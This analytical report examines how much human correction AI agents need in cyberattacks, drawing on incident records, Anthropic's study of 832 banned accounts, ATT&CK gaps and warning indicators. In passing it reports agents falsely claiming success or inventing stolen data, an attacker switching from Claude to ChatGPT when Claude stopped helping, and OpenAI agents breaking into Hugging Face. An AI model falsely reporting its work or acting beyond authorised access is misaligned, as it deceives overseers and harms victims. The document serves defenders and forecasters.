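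Usage data can also change direction for reasons unrelated to the model. Claude Code's longest unattended runs grew until mid-January 2026 and then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the mix of users changed as their total number doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. If attackers' unattended runs shortened in a similar way, that would not show that agents had got worse.

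Experienced users approve fewer of Claude's actions than new users do, but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely have to stop one halfway, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. Some of the change may reflect people adjusting their settings, since Claude Code asks for approval by default. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

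Interruptions can therefore rise while human effort falls. Suppose a new user approves 60 actions at 10 seconds each and never interrupts, which takes 10 minutes. An experienced user turns off approvals and interrupts three times for two minutes each, which takes 6 minutes. Interruptions rise from zero to three, even though the time spent falls by 40%.

People also supervise complicated work less closely than simple work. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own products, a person was involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks such as finding unknown software flaws. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI classifier sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Attackers face the same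 constraint in a long intrusion, so less supervision of an intrusion is weak evidence that the agent needs less.

Claude also stops on its own for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops could reduce corrections by catching misunderstandings before they cause errors, but a person still has to respond.

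### How far open-weight models trail

Many attackers cannot use the best models or would rather avoid a provider that monitors accounts. For them, the need for correction depends on open-weight models, which users can run privately and without safeguards.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on self-contained tasks, but on the ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the self-contained tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then. Open models seem further behind at sustaining a long operation than at individual skills, although AISI considers its range comparison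 weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

Lyptus estimated that open models lag the best closed models by 5.7 months, the same as its estimate of the doubling time. This implies that someone limited to open models would need about twice as many corrections as someone using the best closed model. AISI's estimates of the lag and a 4.7-month doubling time imply 1.8 to 2.8 times as many.

Kimi K3's results show how much the answer depends on the measurement. It completed The Last Ones in July, about three months after the first model did, but in only one of ten attempts. That success rate implies 2.3 stops, around five times as many as for the best closed models that month. Kimi K3 also gained full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tests, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. AISI had warned that the shorter lag did not predict whether open models would repeat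 the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Open models can also be cheap enough that an operator might start again rather than correct an agent. A 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. That helps only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell well short of completing the range on average.

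Among closed models, the lag can be much shorter. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 completed the same range within weeks. Forecasters should therefore be careful with developers' estimates of their own lead.

### What could slow the decline

AISI says its time-horizon estimates do not show how well models would do against defended systems. RAND says tests that measure only attack leave out any help AI gives defenders.

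An active defender could slow the fall in stops. Suppose an agent's own errors cause 4.6 stops in an operation, and the defender causes one more that no improvement in the agent prevents. After the horizon doubles twice, the agent's errors cause 1.2 stops, a fall of 75%, but the total falls by only 61%, from 5.6 to 2.2. The total can't fall below one while the defence stays the same. If the defender improves too, the total may stop falling.

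Rare failures could have a similar effect. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even as average scores rose. Extra compute also helps less where feedback is missing or delayed, so an agent may keep making errors that no feedback reveals. METR expects horizons at very high success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, but it has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks.

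Longer tasks also need more computing. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. When an agent gets stuck, giving it a hint may cost the operator less than paying for the tokens it would need to solve the problem alone.

People's choices affect how many corrections they make more than how many the agent needs. Spies may keep reviewing each stage of an operation because being discovered would have serious consequences, and a reviewer who is already there will fix errors that the agent might have caught later. The number of corrections recorded in such operations could therefore stay steady even while the need for them falls.

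Model progress may slow too. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the fast pace since 2024 depends on companies rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their computing, its use can't grow as quickly, so it predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Results so far in 2026 show little sign of a slowdown on cyber tasks.

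### What could speed it up

If token prices fall, more attackers could afford larger token budgets, and the newest models gain the most from those. An attacker who could afford 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million would benefit without waiting for a new model.

Agents that check their own work better could also save human time, since false claims of success are among the best-documented reasons for correction. Epoch AI's review found that Mythos Preview reported fewer false positives when searching for software flaws, partly because it was good at proving that a flaw was real by building a working attack. People then spend much less time assessing its findings. But a working attack doesn't prove that the stolen data is valuable, so this skill won't expose every false claim.

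The people who supply the remaining corrections may also need less skill. RAND found that hacking tasks non-experts couldn't do with chatbots in 2025 had become broadly accessible to anyone who could install Claude Code. This doesn't by itself reduce the number of corrections needed, but it means more people can supply them.

The need for correction may also drop suddenly. AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so −ln(success rate) gives no finite number of stops for it. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, which implies fewer than about 0.25 stops per run at 95% confidence. No halving time fitted to earlier scores on this network could have predicted that drop in expected corrections, because every earlier score was zero.

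## Recording interventions and knowing what is missed

Comparable counts of corrections in real attacks are missing partly because each company that investigates an attack decides what to report. Anthropic gave a percentage of effort for one campaign, while other accounts give the number of prompts or the hours from start to finish.

### What an incident record should hold

A record that allows comparison needs one line for every intervention and a few facts about the whole operation.

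| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Phase | What the agent was doing when the person stepped in, such as discovery or collection |
| Type | Direction, authorization, correction or upkeep, or two of these if one act did both jobs |
| Cause | For a correction, the kind of failure it repaired, or "unknown" |
| Count | The number of interventions of each type |
| Human minutes | Skilled attention, including time spent reading and checking |
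| Agent actions | Commands or tool calls, with a note of which |
| Verified outcome | What somebody other than the agent confirmed, for every target |
| Model type | Name and version, open or closed weights, and whether it ran on a provider's service |
| Source and confidence | Who supplied each entry, when, and how sure they were |

For example, a tester who spent an hour relabelling printers that the agent had mistaken for file servers would record this as "discovery, correction, misread surroundings, 60 minutes".

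The outcome has to cover abandoned targets too, or the record will leave out the failures that nobody tried to rescue.

Each entry needs its own confidence rating, rather than one for the whole case, because an investigator may know the exact number of prompts but have almost no idea how long the operator spent reading the replies.

### Two cases filled in

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign is one of the better documented cases. Another is a breach of Mexican government bodies that the security firm Gambit Security investigated. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. "Blank" in the table means unknown, not zero.

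| Field | GTG-1002 | Mexican government breach |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Reconnaissance to data theft | Reconnaissance to analysis of stolen data |
| Type | Mostly direction and authorization | Direction, and a change of AI provider that may have been a correction |
| Cause | False claims by the agent, in some reviews | Possibly a refusal |
| Count | Four to six decision points. Corrections: **blank** | More than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code. Corrections: **blank** |
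| Human minutes | 2–10 and 5–20 in two phases. The rest: **blank** | **Blank** |
| Agent actions | Several requests a second at the peak. Total: **blank** | Thousands of reports for the operator, besides the commands it ran |
| Verified outcome | A handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets | Nine organisations and hundreds of millions of citizen records, according to Gambit |
| Model type | Claude, a closed model on Anthropic's service | Claude and GPT-4.1, closed models from two providers |
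| Source | Anthropic's own investigation | Forensic material that Gambit recovered |
| Confidence | High for the approval points, low for the human share of the work | High for the use of AI, moderate for the number of victims |

The number of corrections is blank in both columns. The figure of 1,000 prompts comes from *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's incident-response team. The notice doesn't separate new assignments from repairs, so the number of prompts is a poor substitute for the number of corrections.

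Some of those prompts were probably requests for advice. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* quotes a Gambit executive as saying that the AI's reports gave the operator the next internal targets to attack and the credentials to use. The operator also kept asking where else to find government identity records. The AI supplied some of the direction in this operation and the person acted on it, which the usual picture of a human supervising an agent leaves out.

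The same article says that the attackers turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped being helpful. This is evidence about Anthropic's safeguards if Claude refused, but about the model's ability if it tried and failed. The summary doesn't specify which happened, though an analyst with access to the conversation could probably tell quickly.

The minutes are missing, but one person working eight-hour days for about 50 days would have had at most about 400 hours, or roughly 44 for each of nine organisations. That limit is far too loose to show much about correction.

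Each entry also needs a source and a date, because sources disagree on the number of victims. ThaiCERT counts at least 10 agencies, including one financial institution, whereas Gambit's full report of April 2026 gives nine organisations. The two may have counted the financial institution differently, so a record should keep both figures.

### Who can see what

No single observer can fill in every field.

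| Observer | Type and cause of interventions | Human minutes | Agent actions | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Often, from prompts | Roughly, from pauses | Yes, on its own service | Seldom |
| Investigator with the attacker's files | Often | Roughly | Often | Partly, from stolen data |
| Victim or incident responder | Only by inference | No | Only those that reached the network | Yes, for its own systems |
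| Government | If others report it | If others report it | If others report it | Yes, where victims report it |

AI providers have the best view of interventions, because the operator's prompts and the agent's replies pass through their servers. They can also see pauses. If an agent asks for approval at 11 at night and gets it at 8 the next morning, somebody had to answer, but the nine-hour wait doesn't show whether they spent ten seconds or an hour on the decision.

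However, a provider sees only its own service. The attacker in the Mexican case used two companies' models, so neither company's logs would have shown the whole operation. Providers also have trouble verifying outcomes. Their logs may contain an agent's claim to have copied a database, but agents often invent results, so the claim is weak evidence.

Investigators sometimes recover files or consoles from the attacker's side, as Gambit did. This material can cover the attacker's use of several model providers and of privately run models. But it tends to come from attackers who left something exposed, and more careful ones may supervise their agents differently. It can also miss help given elsewhere, such as a partner explaining over the phone what had gone wrong.

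**Victims and incident responders** see only what reached their own network, and may not know that the attacker used AI. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) warns that much of this activity happens where the target organisation cannot see it. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI's part in malware is often invisible in the finished product, and describes VoidLink, an 88,000-line attack framework that one developer produced with an AI programming tool in under a week.

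Responders therefore have to infer human involvement from timing and behaviour. Suppose the logs show 600 commands in ten minutes, nothing for seven hours, and then another 600 commands in ten minutes. No person types a command every second for that long, so the bursts were automated. During the gap, the agent may have been waiting for its operator to wake up, but it may equally have been busy with another victim, or the attacker's account may have reached a usage limit.

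A change of approach is just as ambiguous. If an intruding agent repeats the same failed login for an hour and then does something much cleverer, a human may have corrected it, but it would leave the same trace if it had corrected itself.

**Governments** can combine what the others report. *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Local Organisations* (Paganini, 2026) covers one example, a Swiss announcement from November 2026. The attacks were the first that Switzerland identified as the work of AI agents, but victims may have mistaken earlier ones for ordinary intrusions.

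A government that holds both the provider's and the victim's logs of an operation could match them by time. The provider's log would show the human interventions, and the victim would confirm whether any data had left its systems. Together they would be the best available record of the operation, if both sides reported it and kept enough detail.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A provider can also study many attackers together. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, so the sample is not random and does not include every account Anthropic banned. They summarized what each account had done and identified the techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

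They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding the threat posed by the attacker, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. A more traditional formula multiplies its factors, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Because this score adds them, someone who built working malware still gets a score even if no victim is known. Guru and colleagues note that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

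The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Most attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement between machines. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, because it includes the model's contribution to the harm.

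Use of Claude also shifted slightly towards work inside networks. From the first half of the year to the second, searching for valid accounts in a compromised network became 8.9% more common and phishing became 8.6% less common. The typical Claude account still used 16 techniques.

Two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were only weakly related to risk. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so they can account for about 8% and 7% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether attackers used a chat window, Claude Code or direct access through software made no clear difference to risk.

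The 54 accounts are the part of the study most relevant to human correction, but there are few of them. The other 778 show little about how much help an agent needs when moving through a network, because their owners may have done that part by hand or with another tool, or may never have got into a network.

The study does not count interventions, but Anthropic probably could, since it has already classified half a million human interruptions of Claude Code in ordinary use. Applying the same method to the banned accounts would give the first sizeable count of corrections in malicious work, at least for the part that ran on Claude.

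#### Growth or better detection

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. Suppose 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 250 low-risk and 125 higher-risk attackers, so 33% of its cases are higher-risk. In the second half, it catches 250 low-risk and 320 higher-risk attackers. Better detection alone has raised the higher-risk share to 56%.

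In this example, the company would have had to raise its detection rate for higher-risk attackers from 25% to 64% in six months, which is a big improvement. A smaller improvement could still explain part of the rise. How the accounts were selected might also matter, because an attacker who has an agent do more of the work leaves a longer log, and accounts with detailed logs were more likely to enter the study.

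The researchers mainly counter that more attackers, including those with low or moderate skill, asked for work inside networks. This is suggestive, but better detection of such requests would produce the same pattern. The study would be more convincing here if it reported the result for accounts caught by a single detection method that stayed the same all year.

Chance is a much less likely explanation. If each half contained about 416 accounts, random variation would almost never produce a gap of 22.6 percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's cases became more serious, and weaker evidence about attackers in general. (It also treats each account as one attacker, though a person can open several.)

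### The missing category in ATT&CK

GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 using 30 techniques, a range that dozens of medium-risk accounts roughly matched and several low-risk accounts exceeded. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to orchestration, meaning that the attackers' software let Claude link one technique to the next and decide what to do along the way. ATT&CK had no identifier for orchestration, for an AI's decision to change course, or for execution without human intervention.

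MITRE's entry for the campaign has separate lines for scanning, using stolen accounts and collecting data, but it records the operator's approval of the final theft only in the free text attached to a technique in MITRE's exfiltration category. The current catalogue describes 61 campaigns. Counting those in which a person approved the theft would require reading the descriptions, and the count would miss any approval they left out.

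The study, published on 3 June 2026, used version 18 of ATT&CK, although MITRE had released version 19 on 28 April. Version 19 split the goal of defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment, so the study refers to 14 goals while the current catalogue has 15. The newer version also includes a technique called *Query Public AI Services*, which covers attackers who use public chatbots to research their targets. It does not change how the catalogue treats autonomous operation.

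In June, Anthropic said that it was discussing the gap with MITRE. On 13 October, MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK, which added what it calls AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and a campaign entry for the Mexican breach. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks nine additions, including direct and indirect prompt injection, which feed hostile instructions to an AI system. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also lists data theft through AI agents. None of the additions named in either source covers an agent that runs a whole attack, so the gap that Anthropic described appears to remain.

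MITRE's rules help explain why. MITRE accepts only behaviour observed in a real operation, and it rejects proposals that an existing technique already covers. Orchestration meets the first requirement because it was observed in GTG-1002 and later cases. It meets the second less clearly, because every command in an orchestrated attack already has an identifier and only the connection between the commands is new.

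There is also a reasonable case for leaving the catalogue as it is. Defenders use ATT&CK to decide what to look for, and a victim often cannot tell whether a person or an agent chose the next step. An identifier that only AI providers could reliably assign would be of limited use to most defenders. Guru and colleagues propose categories that apply across the existing techniques, which would at least let providers and investigators label what they can see without changing those techniques.

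Attack Flow, another MITRE project, may be better suited to recording interventions. Now in its fourth version, it turns evidence from an incident into a connected sequence, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page. That sequence could include a human approval or correction as a step between two agent actions, with its cause and duration in minutes. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is less suitable because it covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks by them.

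### Attacks that never reach the record

Even a perfect form would record only the attacks that somebody noticed, investigated and chose to publish. Anthropic picked its most notable operations for its September report. Gambit found the Mexican breach while testing new ways to search for intruders, according to VentureBeat. Without those tests, the breach might have stayed unknown for longer.

People disagree on how many cases are public. VentureBeat called the Mexican breach the second publicly disclosed attack using Claude in less than a year, but that count omits the extortion case Anthropic had disclosed in August 2025.

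Failed attacks are the most serious omission from estimates of how much correction agents need. An agent that gets stuck outside a network may leave only a few odd log entries, and the victim has no reason to call an investigator. Suppose 20 attacks in 100 succeed after one correction each, and the other 80 fail because each needed five corrections and got none. If only the successes become public, agents appear to need one correction per attack, although the average need across all 100 is 4.2.

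Noisy attacks are also more likely to be detected. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that most AI attacks are noisy, while some Chinese operators go slowly to avoid detection. If those operators slow their agents down by reviewing each step, closely supervised attacks will be under-represented among published cases. But slow attacks don't necessarily involve more supervision, because an operator can tell an agent in advance to go slowly.

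A simple, fully automated AI attack may look like the work of an ordinary script, so nobody records it as an AI attack. Published cases could therefore understate how many attacks already run without human help and overstate how well agents do against difficult targets.

Commercial interests affect how companies describe the cases they publish. An AI company that reports a highly autonomous attack also advertises a capable model. Anthropic's summary of the 832 accounts also describes the company's own safeguards, and by the time of the study Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. But an AI company also has reason to stress that its model needed a human criminal, or that the company caught the criminal quickly. These incentives don't show that a particular figure is wrong, but they are a reason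 to give more weight to counts and times than to phrases such as "largely autonomous", and to note in the record who benefits from the description.

When attackers run models on their own computers, no provider has a log of what they do. Check Point Research finds that most attackers prefer commercial models with their safeguards bypassed to models they host themselves, which suggests that providers still see much of the activity. Like the rest of the evidence, this finding is weaker because private use is harder to observe. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so attackers could switch to hosting their own fairly quickly. Providers would then ban fewer accounts, and their figures could show misuse falling while attacks increased.

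## Turning a falling need for humans into a warning

A warning indicator is a measurement that people watch because a change in it may precede harm. It is useful if it changes before the harm, someone learns of the change in time, and the change makes clear which decision to take. A defender's warning time is the time between the change and the harm, minus the time needed to notice the change and respond.

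Suppose a closed model completes a cyber range unaided, and open-weight models match it 4 to 7 months later, the lag AISI estimates. If the testers take a month to publish and a hospital then needs three months to replace its outdated software, the hospital finishes between just in time and three months early. If the replacement takes seven months, the hospital finishes one to four months too late.

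### How human correction does as an indicator

In principle, a falling need for correction could give early warning, because an operator's capacity grows fastest once little human work is left. Someone who saw the minutes of human work falling could anticipate the steepest growth. But correction figures from real attacks come from operations that have already hurt somebody, so they can only help warn later victims.

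Timing is the biggest weakness. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign two months after detecting it, and its study of banned accounts appeared more than a year after the earliest activity it covered. Even after the delay, most incident records leave the number of corrections blank.

Test results arrive sooner, though not always before release. GPT-6 Astra went on general release on 3 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the public version was harder to misuse than the tested one. Defenders who relied on AISI's publication still learned of the result nearly three months after customers got the model.

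There is also no public rule that requires anyone to act when attackers correct their agents less, although AI companies have policies that require action when a model can attack without people. Human correction is therefore worth tracking alongside other measures, but it is too slow and patchy a warning to use alone.

### A panel of four measures

Four measures together cover most of what a single measure would miss. The lead times below are judgements, because nobody has enough past cases to calculate them.

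| Measure | Likely lead time | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided completion in tests | 4–7 months before open-weight models catch up, but possibly none if the tested model is already on sale | The test has no active defenders, or the testers switched off the safeguards |
| Corrections per verified success in incidents | A few months for later victims, minus the delay in publishing | Operators stop supervising agents that still need help |
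| Operations per operator | Weeks at most, because the growth has already begun | One person starts many operations that achieve nothing |
| Skill of the people still involved | Uncertain, perhaps months | Beginners attempt more attacks and fail |

Unaided completion gives the longest warning because researchers can measure it before a model reaches most attackers. An analyst should record it separately for each kind of network, since a model may finish a weakly defended cyber range every time but fail on a network with a security team.

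Corrections per verified success comes closest to measuring what limits attackers, but it leaves out all failed attempts, so analysts should report the success rate alongside it.

Operations per operator measures scale directly, but a large number can mean very little. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agent accounts, nearly ninety each. Those accounts posted messages, and the ratio didn't show how many of them could carry out a difficult task. The count should therefore include only operations with a target and a known outcome.

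The skill required of the remaining people matters because it determines how many others could replace them. If an attack needs ten minutes a day from an expert, the supply of experts still limits the number of attacks, but that limit goes away if a beginner can do the same work. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who tied the risk to use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". If successful attacks start to come from people without such skills, the number of possible attackers has grown, even if each attack takes as long as before.

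This measure can also miss real change. An expert may write an agent's standing instructions once and sell them to a hundred beginners. The beginners' prompts would then look unskilled, even though the work depends on the expert's knowledge.

### When authorizations fall to zero

Counting all interventions together can produce a false warning. Suppose a security firm runs the same agent on 20 client networks in January and on 20 similar networks in July. In January, a tester approves four steps in each test and fixes the errors found during those reviews. In July, the firm switches off the approvals to save money, and nobody looks at the work until each test ends.

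| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizations | 80 | 0 |
| Corrections supplied | 60 | 0 |
| Successes the agent reported | 17 | 18 |
| Verified successes | 16 | 3 |
| Corrections per verified success | 3.75 | 0 |
| Corrections needed per test | About 3 | About 3 |

Interventions fall from 140 to zero and the agent reports more successes than before, but the agent has not changed. The approvals had given the tester a reason to read its work, so when the approvals stopped, the corrections did too. An analyst who saw only the log would wrongly conclude that the agent no longer needs people.

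Even the number of corrections per verified success falls to zero here, because the agent happened to need no help on the three networks where it succeeded. The problem is visible in the success rate, which dropped from 80% to 15%. To confirm it, the firm could repeat some of the failed July tests with a tester present and count the corrections.

Real attackers have produced something like the July column, when nobody corrected the ARTEX agents that reported imaginary thefts.

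### Thresholds in company policies

Three leading developers publish policies on how they respond to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers most directly to human involvement. It has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and a separate research category for long-range autonomy.

A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

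The High threshold is closer to what a forecaster needs. A model that required ten minutes of human correction per operation each day would not meet the "without human intervention" part of Critical, yet one person could run up to 48 operations with it. High could cover that model because it requires only that a bottleneck be removed, even if people are still involved.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. Its cyber category covers models that assist with an attack, so a model could cause concern while people still do much of the work. Before a model reaches a critical level, "alert thresholds" prompt a closer assessment and a response plan. The thresholds are meant to leave a safety buffer, and the company may test more often if progress is using it up.

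Version 3.1 of that framework, from April 2026, also added lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear earlier. These levels cover biological and similar weapons, and AI research and misalignment, but not cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analyst's summary, notes that the new version requires better protection against model theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. This protection matters for monitoring because nobody could watch what thieves did with a stolen model.

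Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a voluntary framework, took effect on 8 July. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports with rules for outside review. It has no section of cyber tiers like OpenAI's.

| Threshold | Role of human involvement | What it triggers | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
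| OpenAI, High | Automation of whole attacks is one way to qualify | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release | Yes. OpenAI first released a model it treated as High in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | One route requires no human intervention, the other only a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Yes, by GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | The model carries out a long attack without human direction | A report on misalignment safeguards, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category | OpenAI's 1 September post on Astra gives no separate finding |
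| Google DeepMind, critical cyber level | Assistance to human attackers can count | Security for the model's weights, and a safety case before wider release | The framework does not list the models that have reached it |
| Anthropic | No cyber tiers | Risk Reports apply whether or not a model reaches a cyber tier | Not applicable |

A company can also act without a published threshold. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws on its own. Anthropic gave early access to organisations that maintain critical software so they could fix flaws first, and added 150 more in June.

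#### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet tighter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built working attacks on them. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. When it tested attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

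Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. That was long enough for OpenAI to strengthen its own safeguards, but few outside organisations could have rebuilt their defences in that time. (OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the threshold did not cause all of the delay.)

The September post also restates the Critical threshold more loosely, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". That description would also fit a model that still needed an occasional correction. OpenAI's evidence consists of benchmark scores and expert assessments, and it has not published a count of how often a person helped. The rating is therefore good evidence of a large rise in capability, but weaker evidence that the model no longer needs any correction.

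The wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework.

### Testing the indicator on the record

One sequence in the public record seems to support using the level of human involvement as a warning sign. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that people had contributed only 10–20% of the effort in GTG-1002. A year later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had reportedly used ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

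An analyst who had treated the November figure as a warning would have had about ten months to prepare. But one correct warning is weak evidence that an indicator works if the predicted event was likely anyway. Suppose AI-assisted attacks rise in 8 years out of 10, and an analyst thinks the indicator is equally likely to be perfect or useless. A perfect indicator's warnings would always be right, while a useless one that predicted a rise every year would be right 80% of the time. One correct warning would raise the analyst's confidence that the indicator is perfect from 50% to just 56%, and five in a row would raise it to 75%.

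Attacks stay level in only 2 years out of 10, so a correct prediction of no rise would be much more informative. It would raise the analyst's confidence from 50% to 83%, but the record contains no such case.

The November figure was also a single measurement of attackers nobody had measured earlier, so it did not show that the human share had fallen. It counted direction and authorization as well as correction. It also described spies using Claude, while many of the attackers in autumn 2026 used ready-made frameworks with other models.

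Other measurements supported the same warning at about the same time. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models improved from 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. An analyst who tracked only those scores, and not human involvement, would have been just as well prepared for what happened that autumn.

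#### What else could explain the rise

The NCSC attributes the growth in attacks mainly to widely available attack frameworks and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to commercial models without the provider's permission. It says none of the exploited weaknesses were new and the tools gave attackers no capability beyond what a typical attacker already had. On that account, attacks grew because they became cheaper and easier to start.

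Some of the rise may also come from responders getting better at recognizing these attacks. The frameworks are noisy and, for now, easy to detect. Once responders learn what the traces look like, they can identify attacks they would previously have attributed to ordinary scripts. The NCSC has published no counts, so nobody outside it can estimate how much this contributed.

A falling need for human correction could still be part of the explanation, because the NCSC also says the frameworks search exhaustively and learn instantly from failures. An agent that retries after an error without waiting for its operator leaves the operator less to fix. Cheap frameworks and a lower need for correction would then be part of the same change.

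Comparing kinds of attack would help to separate the possible explanations for a rise in attacks. If agents had come to need less correction to steal from cloud accounts but not to attack industrial equipment, and correction were the main limit, thefts should rise first. If both rose together, price or publicity would be a better explanation. An analyst would have to write down the prediction before seeing the incident figures, because it is easy to find a matching pattern afterwards.

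### Volume, cost and speed as rival indicators

Simpler measures have an obvious advantage, since nobody has to reconstruct what an operator was thinking.

Volume is the easiest to understand. Software companies publish their fixes, and national agencies count the incidents that victims report. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, treated such numbers as a sign that attacks would rise.

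That article, from 3 November 2026, notes that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The statements may be compatible, because the first concerned a surge of newly found flaws and the second familiar weaknesses. But the time between September and the NCSC's statement suggests that even a national agency may need two or three months to recognise a rise. The number of attacks also measures harm, so it can be used to warn only of further growth. The number of fixes changes earlier, but it also rises when defenders use AI well.

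A model's price is often public on the day it comes out. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less. An analyst could have seen from a price list that certain attacks were about to become very cheap.

A price list doesn't show whether the attack works, though, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was weak on long operations. The more useful figure is the cost of a verified success:

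(computing cost per attempt + human minutes × cost per minute) ÷ success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $85 in computing, a skilled person costs $100 an hour, and 80% of attempts succeed.

| Human time per attempt | Computing cost per attempt | Cost per verified success |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $85 | $231 |
| 10 minutes | $85 | $127 |
| None | $85 | $106 |
| 10 minutes | $42.50 | $74 |

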